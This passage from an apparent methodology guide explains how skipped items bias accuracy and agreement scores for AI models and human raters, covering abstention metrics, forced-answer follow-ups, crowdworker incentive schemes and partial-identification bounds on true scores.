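Adding error capture and retention and subtracting 1 gives a single measure, *J*. It is 1 if the system skips every item it would get wrong and no others, and 0 if skips are unrelated to correctness. In the invented test, the system would have got 320 questions wrong and skipped 186 of them, so its error capture is 58.1%. It would have got 680 right and answered 566 of them, so its retention is 83.2%. *J* is therefore 0.41. A system that skipped 30% of the questions at random would skip 30% of those it would get wrong and answer 70% of those it would get right, so its *J* would be 0.

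*J* also determines how far answered-item accuracy overstates full-answer accuracy. Coverage *c* is made up of the right answers that the model kept and the errors that it failed to skip. Working through the algebra with *A* and *F* as before gives

A − F = J × F(1 − F) / c

For the invented test, that is 0.414 × 0.68 × 0.32 / 0.7, or the same 12.9 points.

I-CALM is a prompt meant to improve skipping. It contains a request for a confidence score, the points for each outcome (+1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know") and five principles, such as telling the truth. Zong and colleagues compared it with a prompt that only gives permission to say "I don't know". They used questions from PopQA, a set of 14,267 factual questions, many about obscure subjects.

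| Model and prompt | Coverage | Answered-item accuracy | Error capture | Correct-answer retention | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, permission only | 29.0% | 78.0% | 87.7% | 46.8% | 0.345 |
| GPT-5 mini, I-CALM | 56.4% | 64.5% | 63.6% | 80.8% | 0.444 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, permission only | 70.4% | 67.5% | 47.0% | 83.6% | 0.306 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, I-CALM | 70.6% | 67.8% | 50.1% | 87.9% | 0.380 |
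| Llama 3 8B, permission only | 0.2% | 87.9% | 100.0% | 0.6% | 0.006 |
| Llama 3 8B, I-CALM | 44.7% | 48.5% | 68.5% | 80.5% | 0.490 |

When Llama 3 8B is allowed to skip, it has the table's highest accuracy on the questions it answered, but it answered only about 30 and its *J* is nearly zero. With I-CALM, it has the best *J* in the table, even though its accuracy is the lowest.

When a model tends to skip the questions it would get wrong, its score on the questions it answers can overstate its accuracy. With I-CALM, GPT-5 mini was right on 64.5% of the questions it answered, but on only 45.0% of all questions once its forced guesses on the rest were included, a difference of 19.5 points.

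I-CALM was not always the best way to choose which items to skip. For GPT-5 mini, ranking answers by the model's stated confidence and dropping the lowest gave a *J* of 0.482 at the same coverage.

### Separating easier items from better answers

When a developer adds a skip option, accuracy on the answered items may rise because the option made the system more careful or only because those items are easier. *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) separates these two effects by scoring the same items twice.

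They studied models that choose from a list of possible answers without writing out any reasoning, including a commercial model called Jev. Each model answered 2,501 clinical questions, first without a skip option and then with "ABSTAIN" on the list. This gives three accuracies: on all items without the option, on the retained items (those the model still answered in the second run) without the option, and on the retained items with it. The total gain then splits in two:

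total gain = (retained items without the option − all items without it) + (retained items with the option − the same items without it)

The first bracket is the effect of dropping harder items. The second is the change in the answers themselves.

| Model | Skipped | All items, no option | Retained items, no option | Retained items, with option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev-1.13 | 4.5% | 74.9% | 75.5% | 75.2% |
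| Kev-4B | 23.9% | 63.8% | 68.9% | 67.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 2.3% | 72.9% | 73.4% | 74.1% |

With the option to skip items, Jev-1.13 scored 0.3 points higher. The items it kept were easier, which raised its score by about 0.6 points, but its answers to them got 0.3 points worse. Kev-4B, a small open model built to work like Jev, scored 4 points higher. Skipping harder items added about 5 points, but its answers got about 1 point worse. Only Qwen3.8-27B gave better answers with the option than without it.

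Patients may benefit if Kev-4B skips the cases it is likely to get wrong and a doctor takes them over, but it would be a mistake to credit the option to skip with improving the model's judgement. Differences of a few tenths of a point, like Jev's, could also easily be due to chance, and the study gives no confidence intervals for them.

### Groups for which skipping helps less

A good overall result can hide groups of items on which skipping helps little or does harm. Erik Jones and colleagues showed this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), which studied image and text classifiers that skip items when their confidence is low. Across five datasets, skipping could raise average accuracy while widening the gaps between groups, and for some groups, accuracy on the remaining items fell as the classifiers skipped more.

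Skipping the least confident answers can leave errors in place when a classifier relies on a misleading cue. For example, a classifier that has learned to recognize waterbirds partly by the water behind them will be confidently wrong about some waterbirds photographed on land, and a rule that keeps the most confident answers will keep those errors. When Jones and colleagues trained models to have similar accuracy in every group before any skipping, skipping helped every group. *Fair Selective Classification via Sufficiency* (Joshua Lee and colleagues, 2021) proves that skipping improves accuracy for all groups if a given confidence score means the same chance of being right in each of them.

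Those studies used classifiers with a numerical confidence cutoff, and the pattern does not always hold for language models that decide for themselves when to skip. Zong and colleagues split PopQA into common and rare facts by page views of the relevant Wikipedia articles. GPT-4o mini, an older model, was much less accurate on rare facts but better at choosing which of those questions to skip. With I-CALM, its *J* was 0.568 on rare facts and 0.388 on common ones. The invented system also gains more where it is weaker. Skipping raises its accuracy from 88% to 90% on easy questions and from 38% to 50% on hard ones. An evaluator can't assume either pattern, so the follow-up should include enough skipped items from each group to compute *J* separately.

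### When asking again changes the answer

The main weakness of a forced-answer follow-up is that changing the prompt can change the answer. The evaluator wants to know what the system would have answered if it hadn't skipped the item, but the follow-up shows what it answers when told that it can't skip.

Du and colleagues' two runs differed only in the skip option, so their retained items show the size of the problem. Depending on the model, accuracy on those items fell by as much as 3.5 points or rose by as much as 2.6. Moon's results also vary by model. On average across the 12 main checkpoints, answers given with the "I abstain" line were about as accurate as those given under an instruction never to abstain. But for Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model, the never-abstain answers were about 8 points more accurate on the same questions.

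Forced guesses are also sensitive to prompt wording that has nothing to do with forcing. Zong and colleagues tried their prompt with different subsets of its five principles. On the same questions, and counting its forced guesses, GPT-5 mini was wrong 55.0% of the time with all five principles and 61.4% of the time with only the principle against making assumptions without evidence. Their protocol also asks for the best guess in the same response as the "I don't know", so the model writes the guess just after saying it has no answer. It may put less effort into that guess than into an ordinary answer, which would make the skipped items look harder than they are.

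Running the entire test again without the skip option avoids that problem and measures full-answer accuracy directly. The result can differ from the one obtained by forcing answers to only the skipped items. On FLD, GPT-5.4-nano got 23.2% of all items right with the "Unknown" option and skipped 69.4%. When forced to answer the skipped items, it got 52.5% of them right, bringing its total to 59.6%. It scored 61.9% in the run that never offered the option. If the developer plans to remove the option from the product, the complete run is the better guide because it matches how people will use the system.

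Whichever design an evaluator chooses, it helps to put some of the *answered* items through the forced-answer prompt too, as a control. If accuracy on them stays about the same, the prompt probably hasn't changed much besides making the system answer. If accuracy changes by five percentage points, the estimate for the skipped items could be off by a similar amount.

The SimpleQA results from Kalai and colleagues include a rough control of this kind. Telling o4-mini to make a best guess changed the share of questions it got right by only 0.4 points. It had skipped almost nothing before, so the instruction had little effect on the answers it already gave. GPT-5-mini, which had skipped 63.2% of the questions, gained 5.8 points. If the instruction had equally little effect on the answers GPT-5-mini already gave, the model got only about 9% of the skipped questions right, compared with 43% of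 those it had originally answered.

Some items will remain unanswered even after a follow-up. If the invented system declined 40 of its 300 skipped questions a second time, the evaluator would have an estimate for only the other 260. The 40 are probably not typical of the rest, so the evaluator should report them as unknown rather than assume the system would have got 38% of them right.

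## Finding out what human raters skip and why

A language model receives every question the evaluator sends, so its skips are easy to count. Human raters on a crowdsourcing platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk choose which jobs to accept, which items to skip within a job, and when to stop. Any of these choices can change which items get judged or who judges them, but the choices may not appear in the platform's data.

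### Accepting a job, skipping an item and stopping early

| Choice | What it usually leaves in the data | What the evaluator should record |
|---|---|---|
| Which jobs to accept | Nothing about people who looked and declined | How many people opened each job, and the background of those who took it |
| Which items to skip | A blank, a "don't know", or a guess if the form has no way to skip | Separate codes for a blank, "don't know" and "none of these" |
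| When to stop | Missing items at the end, or nothing if the platform discards unfinished jobs | The order of the items, the time spent on each, and the last one opened |

A labelling job can have selection bias even when raters skip no items. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) apply survey research methods to data labelling in *Position*. They argue that bias arises when the people most willing to do a job also tend to give a particular label. For example, a cyclist who is annoyed by cars in bike lanes may be more likely to accept a job labelling photos of possible violations, and also more likely to see a violation in an unclear photo. The evaluator can't detect this from the completed labels alone, and needs information about the raters to compare them with the people whose judgements they are meant to represent.

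Unfinished jobs are also hard to study, because platforms normally don't show them to the people paying for the work. Han, Roitero and colleagues (2019), in *All Those Wasted Hours*, got around this by logging each step on their own server. In each job, posted on the platform Figure Eight, workers judged how relevant eight documents were to a topic. Workers completed 7,067 jobs and abandoned 11,563. In two-thirds of the abandoned jobs, they left before judging any documents, which is closer to declining a job than to stopping partway.

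Judgements from abandoned jobs agreed with expert judgements much less than those from completed jobs did, averaging 0.33 compared with 0.74 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An evaluator who used only completed jobs would therefore overestimate how well everyone who started judging could do the task. Losing the abandoned jobs matters less to someone who just wants good labels. When Han and colleagues used the labels to rank search systems, those from completed jobs gave a ranking closer to the experts' than those from abandoned jobs did.

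Some of the difference in quality comes from the checks that workers had to pass before submitting. In 2,155 of the abandoned jobs, the worker had judged all eight documents at least once but hadn't passed the checks. In a separate experiment, adding quality checks raised the abandonment rate from 47% to 92%.

Han and colleagues also surveyed 100 workers on Figure Eight and 100 on Mechanical Turk about why they abandon jobs. On Figure Eight, over 40% mentioned poor instructions, nearly 32% mentioned subjective tasks, where they couldn't tell how their answers would be graded, and about 28% said they were protecting their accuracy record. On Mechanical Turk, 62.5% mentioned low pay, and the same share mentioned the time a job takes. Evaluators can often adjust for a job's length because it is easy to record, but a worker's doubt about what counts as a right answer is harder to observe and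 more likely to be related to whether the answer would have been right.

Skips within a job are the easiest to see, if the form allows them. Eckman and colleagues describe a long dispute among survey researchers over "don't know" options. Some think these options invite people to avoid effort, while others think forcing an answer produces made-up opinions. Early evidence from labelling is reassuring. In one experiment they cite, fewer than 3% of raters chose "don't know" when it was offered, and the overall distribution of labels didn't change. In another project, raters marked their labels as uncertain more often for some genres of text, and a model also did worse on those genres.

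A rater can also skip work without leaving a blank. Eckman and colleagues describe survey respondents who learn that answering "yes" brings follow-up questions and start answering "no" to finish sooner. A labelling form with follow-up questions gives raters the same incentive. A rater may be doing this if they choose the answer that avoids follow-ups more and more often as the job goes on, even though the items are in random order.

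### How skips raise agreement between raters

Evaluators often judge the quality of labels by how well raters agree. They usually compute agreement only on items that both raters judged. If two raters each judge 70% of the items and skip independently, that is only 49% of the items. If they would have disagreed more on the other items, measured agreement is too high, for the same reason that accuracy computed only on answered items is too high.

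But counting every blank as an answer can make measured agreement far too low. In *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation*, Ohman and Koufakou (2026) had three research assistants label the emotions in 1,677 sentences of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. One assistant assigned an emotion to only 184 sentences. Ohman and Koufakou measured agreement with macro-F1, which scores how well two people's choices match for each emotion, with 1 being a perfect match, and averages the scores over the eight emotions.

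| Pair of assistants | All 1,677 sentences | The 184 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse labeller and assistant 1 | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| Sparse labeller and assistant 3 | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| Assistants 1 and 3 | 0.38 | 0.49 |

Ohman and Koufakou think the higher figures better describe the sparse labeller. The form had a "no emotion" option, so they treat a blank as a missing judgement. They conclude that this assistant had mostly not done the task and wasn't inherently inconsistent. A rough calculation supports them. Assistant 1 assigned an emotion to 1,593 sentences. Even if each person had given one emotion per sentence and they had matched on all 184, counting the blanks as "no emotion" would have limited an F1 score pooled over all emotions to about 0.21.

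The choice of sentences matters too. Assistants 1 and 3 left few blanks, but their agreement also rose, from 0.38 on all sentences to 0.49 on the 184. These sentences seem to have been easier to agree on, although with so few of them, chance may explain part of the rise. The sparse labeller's agreement with the other two, 0.38–0.39, should therefore be compared with 0.49, which makes it about 0.1 lower. Comparing it with 0.38 would wrongly suggest that all three agreed equally well.

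Raters are sometimes right to decline to judge an item. In *IMPACTeen*, Szczęsny, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026) collected 5,100 sets of judgements on 1,021 short texts in which someone tries to influence a teenager. Raters judged, among other things, whether the target gave in. Their agreement on this was very high, with a kappa of 0.914 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and its maximum is 1). But the calculation left out the 2,032 "hard to assess" responses, so it covers 603 of the texts, which Szczęsny and colleagues caution is a reduced subset.

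There is a good case that the high figure describes those texts accurately. A language model wrote them to a specification that allowed the outcome to be unclear, so that a reader can't tell whether the target gives in. The specification paired this outcome with single utterances and other very short texts. For such a text, "hard to assess" is the correct rating, and forcing a yes or no would only add noise.

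The published counts also suggest that raters tended to decline the same texts. About 49% of the 5,100 records have a yes or no answer to this question, because some raters also left it blank, mostly after finding no attempt at influence. If the missing answers had been unrelated to the text, both raters would have answered yes or no in about 24% of the pairs rating the same text, but both did in about 39%.

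Still, the kappa leaves out disagreements about whether a text can be judged. If one rater says that the target gave in and another says that the text is hard to assess, the pair doesn't count. It would be better to report separately how often raters agree that a text can be judged and how well they agree when they both judge it.

### Whether people choose the items they can do

It isn't yet clear how much people gain by choosing their own items. Bennett, Benjamin and Steyvers (2017) tested this in *A Bayesian model of knowledge and metacognitive control*, using 100 two-choice general-knowledge questions on Mechanical Turk. The 83 participants saw the questions in five blocks of 20 and rated the difficulty of each one. After rating each block, the 39 participants randomly assigned to choose their own questions selected five to answer, and the other 44 answered five picked at random.

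People who chose their questions got 86.1% right, compared with 67.3% for those who didn't. Because the groups and the assigned questions were both random, 67.3% is also an estimate of what the choosers would have scored on all 100 questions. At 25% coverage, the formula from the first section gives an accuracy of about 61% on the questions they skipped. They skipped many questions they could have answered because the design required everyone to leave 15 questions in each block.

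The choosers also did better than the assigned group when Bennett and colleagues compared the two groups on the same questions. People were therefore selecting both easy questions and questions they personally knew the answers to, so adjusting for each question's difficulty would remove only part of the bias.

Bennett and colleagues built a statistical model to relate the two kinds of performance. For each person and question, the model includes a hidden yes-or-no variable for whether the person believes they know the answer. This belief is more likely if the person is more confident in their own knowledge or the question is more familiar. In the model, people mostly choose questions they believe they know the answer to, and the chance of a right answer to each question depends on whether the person holds that belief. They fitted the model to both groups at once, so the answers to assigned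 questions helped to show how accurate people are when they can't choose.

The model predicted 67.1% for assigned questions, almost exactly the observed figure, but only 79.0% for chosen ones. It reproduced about 12 points of the 19-point gap between the groups. It also correctly estimated that the groups were about equally able, which a simple comparison of their scores would have missed. An evaluator who had only self-selected answers would have less information and should expect larger errors.

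Choosing also helped when Bennett and colleagues combined people's answers by taking the most common answer to each question. The choosers' combined answers were right on 79% of all questions, compared with 73% for the assigned group. The 79% counts seven questions that nobody chose as wrong. On the other 93, their combined answers were right about 85% of the time. Bennett, Benjamin, Mistry and colleagues (2018), in *Making a Wiser Crowd*, again found that combined answers were more accurate when people volunteered them than when they were forced to answer.

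In simulations with the 2017 model, individuals who chose which questions to answer became more accurate when the questions varied more in difficulty. But their combined answers became less accurate, because everyone avoided the same hard questions.

These benefits depend on people knowing what they know, and people often misjudge it. In *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess* (Baldiga, 2012), a working paper later published in *Management Science*, lab participants answered 20 history questions and estimated their chance of being right on each. They earned more on average if their estimates were honest. Their estimates averaged about 76%, but they got only about 62% right. The average estimate was roughly 81% for right answers and 68% for wrong ones. Their confidence was therefore somewhat informative, but a rule such as "skip anything below 50%" would have let many errors through.

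Crowd workers also take on work they don't do well enough. In the logs from Han and colleagues, workers reached the end of all eight documents in 9,222 jobs and failed the quality checks on their first attempt in 38% of those jobs. Some of those failures reflect haste, since one check required a minimum time on most documents. Still, accepting and finishing a job is weak evidence that a worker can do it.

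The two sets of findings are compatible. Bennett and colleagues' participants saw 20 questions at once and had to pick the best five, so they only had to rank the questions. Raters who decide item by item whether to skip have to compare their chance of being right on each item with a fixed standard, and overconfidence harms those decisions more than it harms a ranking.

### Paying raters to skip honestly

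Raters also need a reason to skip the items they are unsure of. If they earn money for every item they complete, a guess pays as well as a careful answer. *Double or Nothing* (Shah and Zhou, 2014) proposes a bonus that makes honest skipping the best strategy. The evaluator mixes some questions with known answers, called gold questions, into the job and bases the bonus on those alone. Raters don't know which questions are gold, so they should treat every question as if it might count.

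Suppose the job contains three gold questions, the largest possible bonus is 80 cents, and the evaluator wants answers only from raters who are more than 50% sure. The rule is:

1. The bonus starts at 10 cents.
2. Each right answer to a gold question doubles it.
3. Each skipped gold question leaves it unchanged.
4. One wrong answer to a gold question reduces it to zero.

A rater earns 80 cents for three right answers, 40 cents for two right answers and a skip, and nothing for two right answers and a wrong one.

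To see why this makes skipping honest, suppose a rater expects a bonus of *B* from the other gold questions. Skipping this question leaves the expected bonus at *B*. Answering it with probability *q* of being right changes the expected bonus to 2qB, because a right answer doubles the bonus and a wrong one removes it. Answering is better when 2qB > B, which means q > 50% however large the bonus is. Multiplying the bonus by 1/T for a right answer, instead of doubling it, changes the threshold to *T*. This has the same effect as a penalty score with the same threshold.

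An ordinary sum of points can create the same incentive. With the same 80-cent maximum, the evaluator could pay about 27 cents for each right gold answer, 13 cents for each skip and nothing for an error. But on questions with two options, a rater who guessed at random or skipped everything would earn 40 cents on average, compared with 10 cents under double or nothing.

Shah and Zhou prove that their rule is the only one that rewards honest skipping and also pays the minimum to a rater whose attempted gold answers are all wrong. The proof is short. For a rater who is exactly *T* sure, answering and skipping must pay the same on average:

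T × (pay if right) + (1 − T) × (pay if wrong) = pay if skipped

If the minimum payment is zero, a rater who gets one gold question wrong and skips the rest must be paid zero. If the rater instead answers one of the skipped questions, the weighted average of the pay if that answer is right and the pay if it is wrong must still be zero. Neither can be negative, so both are zero. Repeating this step shows that a single error always reduces the bonus to zero. When there are no errors, setting the pay for a wrong answer to zero in the equation means that a right answer must pay 1/T times as much as a skip.

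Shah and Zhou then ran nine tasks on Mechanical Turk, ranging from labelling images to transcribing speech. In each task, 35 workers had no skip option and earned a fixed amount per right answer, 35 could skip questions and were paid double or nothing, and 35 stated how confident they were and were paid under an extended version of that rule. The second and third groups had much lower error rates on the questions they attempted than the first, and in most tasks they cost the same or less.

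Lower error rates on attempted questions could mean only that workers had skipped the hard ones. Shah and Zhou therefore also combined the answers of 3 to 11 workers by majority vote in the five multiple-choice tasks and scored the result on every question. The version that allowed skipping had fewer errors in most comparisons, often half as many or fewer, which is better evidence that skipping improved the final labels.

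The experiments don't show how much of the gain came from the payment rule. No group had a skip button with ordinary pay, so the button alone might have produced much of the gain. Shah and Zhou call the results preliminary and doubt that workers fully understood the rule after such a short time. They expect the incentive to matter more once workers have worked under the rule for longer or have more money at stake.

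The rule also relies on raters knowing how likely they are to be right. In a simulation, Shah and Zhou made raters' confidence somewhat inaccurate, and skipping still helped about as much. But the simulated errors went in both directions, whereas Baldiga's participants were overconfident by about 15 percentage points on average. With a threshold of 50%, a rater with that bias would answer any item they had more than a 35% chance of getting right. The evaluator could raise the threshold to 65% to compensate, but then well-calibrated raters would skip too much.

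### Better labels for a less representative set of items

Even if the payment rule works perfectly, the labelled items aren't a representative sample. Shah and Zhou point out that skipped labels are not missing at random, because skipping depends on how hard the question is. Honest skipping removes labels that are likely to be wrong, which is useful for training a model or building an answer key, but it also removes the items that raters find hard, which is a problem when estimating how common something is.

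Suppose a rater is given 1,000 chatbot replies to check, 600 on easy topics and 400 on hard ones. The chatbot's replies are unacceptable 5% of the time on easy topics and 30% of the time on hard ones, so 150 of them, or 15%, are unacceptable. The rater skips in the same pattern as the selective system in the invented test, judging 540 easy replies and 160 hard ones. If every judgement is correct and the skipped replies are no better or worse than the judged ones of the same difficulty, the rater finds 27 + 48 = 75 unacceptable replies among 700, or 10.7%. Skipping alone makes the estimated failure rate more than four percentage points too low.

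Better incentives can make selection bias worse. If raters get better at recognizing and skipping replies they can't judge, and the chatbot fails more often on those replies, the collected labels become more accurate but the chatbot's failure rate looks lower. Paying raters to judge every reply would give noisier labels on a more representative sample.

Shah and Zhou suggest using the pattern of skips to find the difficult questions, then passing those to an expert or to more raters. In the example, if an expert judged the 300 skipped replies, or a random sample of them, the evaluator could produce an estimate for the whole set. The evaluator can also vary payment at random between raters, which can help correct for skipping.

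### People who know the same but skip differently

Skipping also depends on a rater's habits and attitude to risk, so a person who skips a lot doesn't necessarily know less. Baldiga designed the history test to separate willingness to guess from knowledge. The 406 participants first answered 20 multiple-choice questions that they were free to skip. They then accepted or declined a series of bets, which measured their attitude to risk. Finally, in a forced-answer follow-up, they answered the same 20 questions again without being able to skip.

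Each question had four options. A right answer earned one point, and a wrong answer lost either nothing or a quarter of a point, depending on the group. With no penalty, all but one of the 102 participants answered everything. With the quarter-point penalty, the answering threshold is 0.25 / 1.25, or 20%. Even a random guess has a 25% chance of being right, so anyone trying to maximize their average score should still have answered every question. But many people skipped some:

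| Group with the quarter-point penalty | Men: questions skipped | Women: questions skipped |
|---|---|---|
| Told only that these were history questions | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| Told that the questions came from SAT practice tests | 1.1 | 2.0 |

Differences in knowledge don't explain why women skipped more questions than men. Among people with the same result on a question in the forced round, women were about 6 percentage points more likely than men to have skipped it, compared with an average skip rate of 11%. Women were no less confident in their answers, but they were more cautious with the bets. The later published version of *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess* attributes less than half of the gap to attitudes to risk. Mentioning the SAT reduced skipping by nearly half for both men and women, so a small change in the instructions can matter as much as who the raters are.

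The same pattern appears outside the laboratory. In *Brave boys and play-it-safe girls*, Iriberri and Rey-Biel (2021) studied about 10,000 multiple-choice maths tests. Blank answers earned a reward on half of the questions and scored the same as wrong answers on the other half. Female participants left more questions blank than male participants did when blanks earned a reward.

These findings are a problem for Shah and Zhou's rule, which predicts that everyone with the same confidence will make the same choice. Shah and Zhou argue that crowd workers do so many small tasks that they can reasonably aim for the highest average pay. This argument is plausible for experienced workers but much less so for someone doing a single job, especially when one mistake can lose them the entire bonus.

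Equally good raters can also get very different scores if one is more willing to guess. Suppose two raters know as much as the selective system in the invented test, but one skips as that system does and the other guesses instead. The cautious rater will score 12.9 points higher on the items judged, but 11.4 points lower if skips count as not correct.

Mixing cautious and bold raters affects the labels too. On doubtful items, more of the labels will come from people who are willing to guess. If those people also tend to judge differently, for example by being slower to call a message offensive, the labels on doubtful items will lean their way even if the original group of raters was balanced. (People who leave a randomised study partway through can upset the balance between its groups in a similar way.)

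To compare raters fairly, an evaluator can let them skip items during the main job, then have them all judge the same random sample of items with no skip option. The forced judgements measure what each rater knows, and comparing them with the earlier skips shows how willing each rater was to guess. As with AI systems, the sample should include some items that each rater had already judged, as a control.

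## Setting limits on the true score when skipped items stay unknown

An evaluator can't always get answers to skipped items. The developer may have withdrawn the model, the raters may have moved on to other work, and some items stay blank even after a forced-answer follow-up. The available answers still limit what the true score could be.

### Counting every skip as wrong, then as right

In the invented test, the system got 566 questions right and 134 wrong, and skipped 300. If it would have answered every skipped question wrong, its full-answer accuracy is 566 / 1,000, or 56.6%. If it would have answered them all right, its accuracy is 866 / 1,000, or 86.6%. The true figure, 68.0%, lies between these worst-case bounds.

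The identity from the first section gives the general rule. Accuracy on skipped items, *K*, can't be below 0 or above 1, so

cA ≤ F ≤ cA + (1 − c)

The lower limit is the share of all items answered correctly, and the upper limit is one minus the share answered incorrectly. The distance between them is 1 − c, the share of items skipped. Higher accuracy on the answered items raises both limits but doesn't narrow the range.

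Manski derived these bounds for a survey of homeless people in Minneapolis in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem* (1988), a discussion paper that became a journal article in 1989. Interviewers spoke to 106 homeless men and tried to find them again six months later. They found 64, of whom 21 had a home. The share housed was therefore between 20%, if none of the other 42 had a home, and 59%, if all of them did. Manski suggests that economists had overlooked this simple calculation partly because they were focused on finding a single value. *Mostly Unidentified?* (2019), an econometrics blog post, explains that he applied the same idea to the effects of treatments in 1990. Nobody sees how untreated people would have done with the treatment, so he filled in the lowest and highest possible outcomes.

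The method also works for ratings. Suppose raters score 70% of a chatbot's replies on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average is 4. The average for all replies is then between 3.1 (if every skipped reply deserved a 1) and 4.3 (if every one deserved a 5). If a measure has no maximum, such as the minutes needed to correct a reply, the average has no upper limit, but the median does. If 30% of the times are missing, the median of all the times lies between the 29th and 71st percentiles of the recorded ones, according to the formulas in Molinari (2020), *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*.

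A larger test doesn't narrow the range. If the system skipped 30% of 10,000 questions, 3,000 answers would be unknown, and the limits would still be 30 points apart. Molinari contrasts this with sampling error, which shrinks as a sample grows. Only better data can narrow the range. Suppose a follow-up recovered answers to 260 of the 300 skipped questions, and 104 were right. The limits would then be 67.0% and 71.0%, four points apart, provided the follow-up didn't change the answers.

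Even wide bounds can sometimes show which of two scores is higher. The system's accuracy is between 81% and 91% on easy questions, and between 20% and 80% on hard ones. So it must be at least one percentage point more accurate on the easy questions, however it would have answered the skipped ones.

### Adding assumptions one at a time

Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, recommends starting with no assumptions about the missing answers, then adding assumptions and showing how the range shrinks. He also states a "Law of Decreasing Credibility", under which stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible. For the invented test, each row below adds an assumption to those in the rows above.

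| Assumption added | Lower limit | Upper limit | Width (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6% | 86.6% | 30.0 |
| Skipped questions are no easier for the system than answered ones | 56.6% | 80.9% | 24.3 |
| Guesses on skipped four-option questions do at least as well as chance | 64.1% | 80.9% | 16.8 |
| Skipped questions are no easier within each difficulty level | 64.1% | 74.0% | 9.9 |

**If skipped questions are no easier than answered ones**, *K* is at most *A*, so full-answer accuracy can't be higher than answered-item accuracy. The 80.9% that a developer might have advertised as the system's score becomes its upper limit. Manski and Pepper studied one-directional assumptions of this kind in 2000, and Yasenov, an economist, describes them as the usual next step after the worst-case bounds.

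When the score is a failure rate, the assumption raises the lower limit instead. The rater in the previous section judged 700 chatbot replies, found 75 unacceptable and skipped 300. The failure rate for all 1,000 replies is therefore between 7.5% and 37.5%. If the skipped replies are unacceptable at least as often as the judged ones, the lower limit rises to 10.7%.

The best check is a follow-up that requires answers to the skipped items, but results from similar systems can also help. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained small models with different penalties for wrong answers. The version trained with no penalty almost never skipped, so they could measure its accuracy on problems the other versions skipped. On a set of competition maths problems, the version with a penalty of 1 skipped 154. The no-penalty version got 33.6% of those right, compared with 88.5% of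 the full set.

The always-answering version also scored below its overall accuracy on each of the other nine sets of skipped questions that Mohamadi and colleagues report. The smallest gap was 1.5 points, for a version that had skipped nearly every question in its test. This evidence is indirect, because the always-answering version is a different model and might not answer as the skipping versions would have.

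The assumption can fail when a system skips items for reasons other than difficulty, as Claude Fable 5 did because of its safety filters. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a pilot study of questions that a model's source material only partly covers, separates safety refusals from other skips because a model that refuses more would otherwise look more careful. An evaluator setting bounds should do the same. If 50 of the invented system's 300 skips were refusals, and the evaluator assumed nothing about those 50, the upper limit would rise from 80.9% to 81.8%.

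**Guesses do at least as well as chance.** If every question has four options, *K* is then at least 25%. The system would have got at least 75 of the 300 skipped questions right, which raises the lower limit to 641 / 1,000. In the study by Mohamadi and colleagues, the version that always answered got between 36% and 51% right on the six sets of skipped medical questions, all with four options. But in the tests by Ling and colleagues, GPT-5.4-nano did barely better than chance on the FLD puzzles it had skipped. The assumption can fail if the wrong options are tempting, as they may be in a test made up of questions that earlier models got wrong. It also barely raises the lower limit when the answers are free text, because a random guess is hardly ever right.

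A stronger assumption is that **skipped questions are no easier than answered ones within each difficulty level**, rather than just across the whole test. The system was right on 90% of the easy questions it answered and 50% of the hard ones. Under this assumption, it would have got at most 54 of the 60 skipped easy questions and 120 of the 240 skipped hard ones right, which puts the upper limit on its true score at 740 out of 1,000. An evaluator who assumed that skipped and answered questions of the same level were *equally* easy would report 74.0% as a single estimate.

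An evaluator can't refute any of these assumptions using the original answers, so they should publish the whole table and let readers use the last row whose assumptions they accept.

### Which of two models knows more

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on SimpleQA. The results differ somewhat from those Kalai and colleagues published later, and both models are now old, so the comparison is useful only as an illustration.

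| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Skipped | 52% | 1% |
| Answered-item accuracy | 45.8% | 24.2% |
| Worst-case bounds | 22% to 74% | 24% to 25% |
| Bounds if skipped questions are no easier | 22% to 45.8% | 24% to 24.2% |

These results don't show which model would get more questions right if both had to answer everything, because o4-mini's range lies inside the other model's. Assuming that skipped questions are no easier than answered ones doesn't settle this. The assumption about chance doesn't help either, since SimpleQA isn't multiple choice.

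But the bounds do show that gpt-5-thinking-mini would need to get more than 3 / 52, or about 6%, of its skipped questions right to pass 25%, the most that o4-mini could score. If it got fewer than about 4% right, it would be behind o4-mini. (OpenAI rounded its percentages, which could move these thresholds by two or three points.) The follow-up by Kalai and colleagues implied that GPT-5-mini got about 9% of its skipped questions right. That suggests that gpt-5-thinking-mini would have scored higher than o4-mini, but the margin is small and the figure comes from a different set of results.

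### Allowing for sampling error too

The limits so far describe accuracy on one set of questions. If the 1,000 invented questions are a random sample from a larger pool, another sample would give slightly different limits. The standard error, which measures how much an estimate typically varies between samples, is 1.57 percentage points for the lower limit and 1.08 for the upper limit.

Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, show how to combine both kinds of uncertainty in one interval. It runs from

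lower limit − C × (its standard error)

to

upper limit + C × (its standard error)

An ordinary 95% confidence interval uses *C* = 1.96, which leaves a 2.5% chance of error on each side. But when the bounds are far apart, the true score can be close to only one of them. If the true score is near the upper bound, the whole interval will almost never lie above it. The evaluator can therefore allow a 5% chance of error at each end, which makes *C* about 1.645. For the invented test, this gives an interval from 54.0% to 88.4%.

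Using 1.645 every time would cause trouble when a system skips very little. With no skips the two limits are the same, the true score can be missed on either side, and the interval would cover it only 90% of the time. Imbens and Manski therefore choose *C* to solve

Φ(C + width / larger standard error) − Φ(−C) = 0.95

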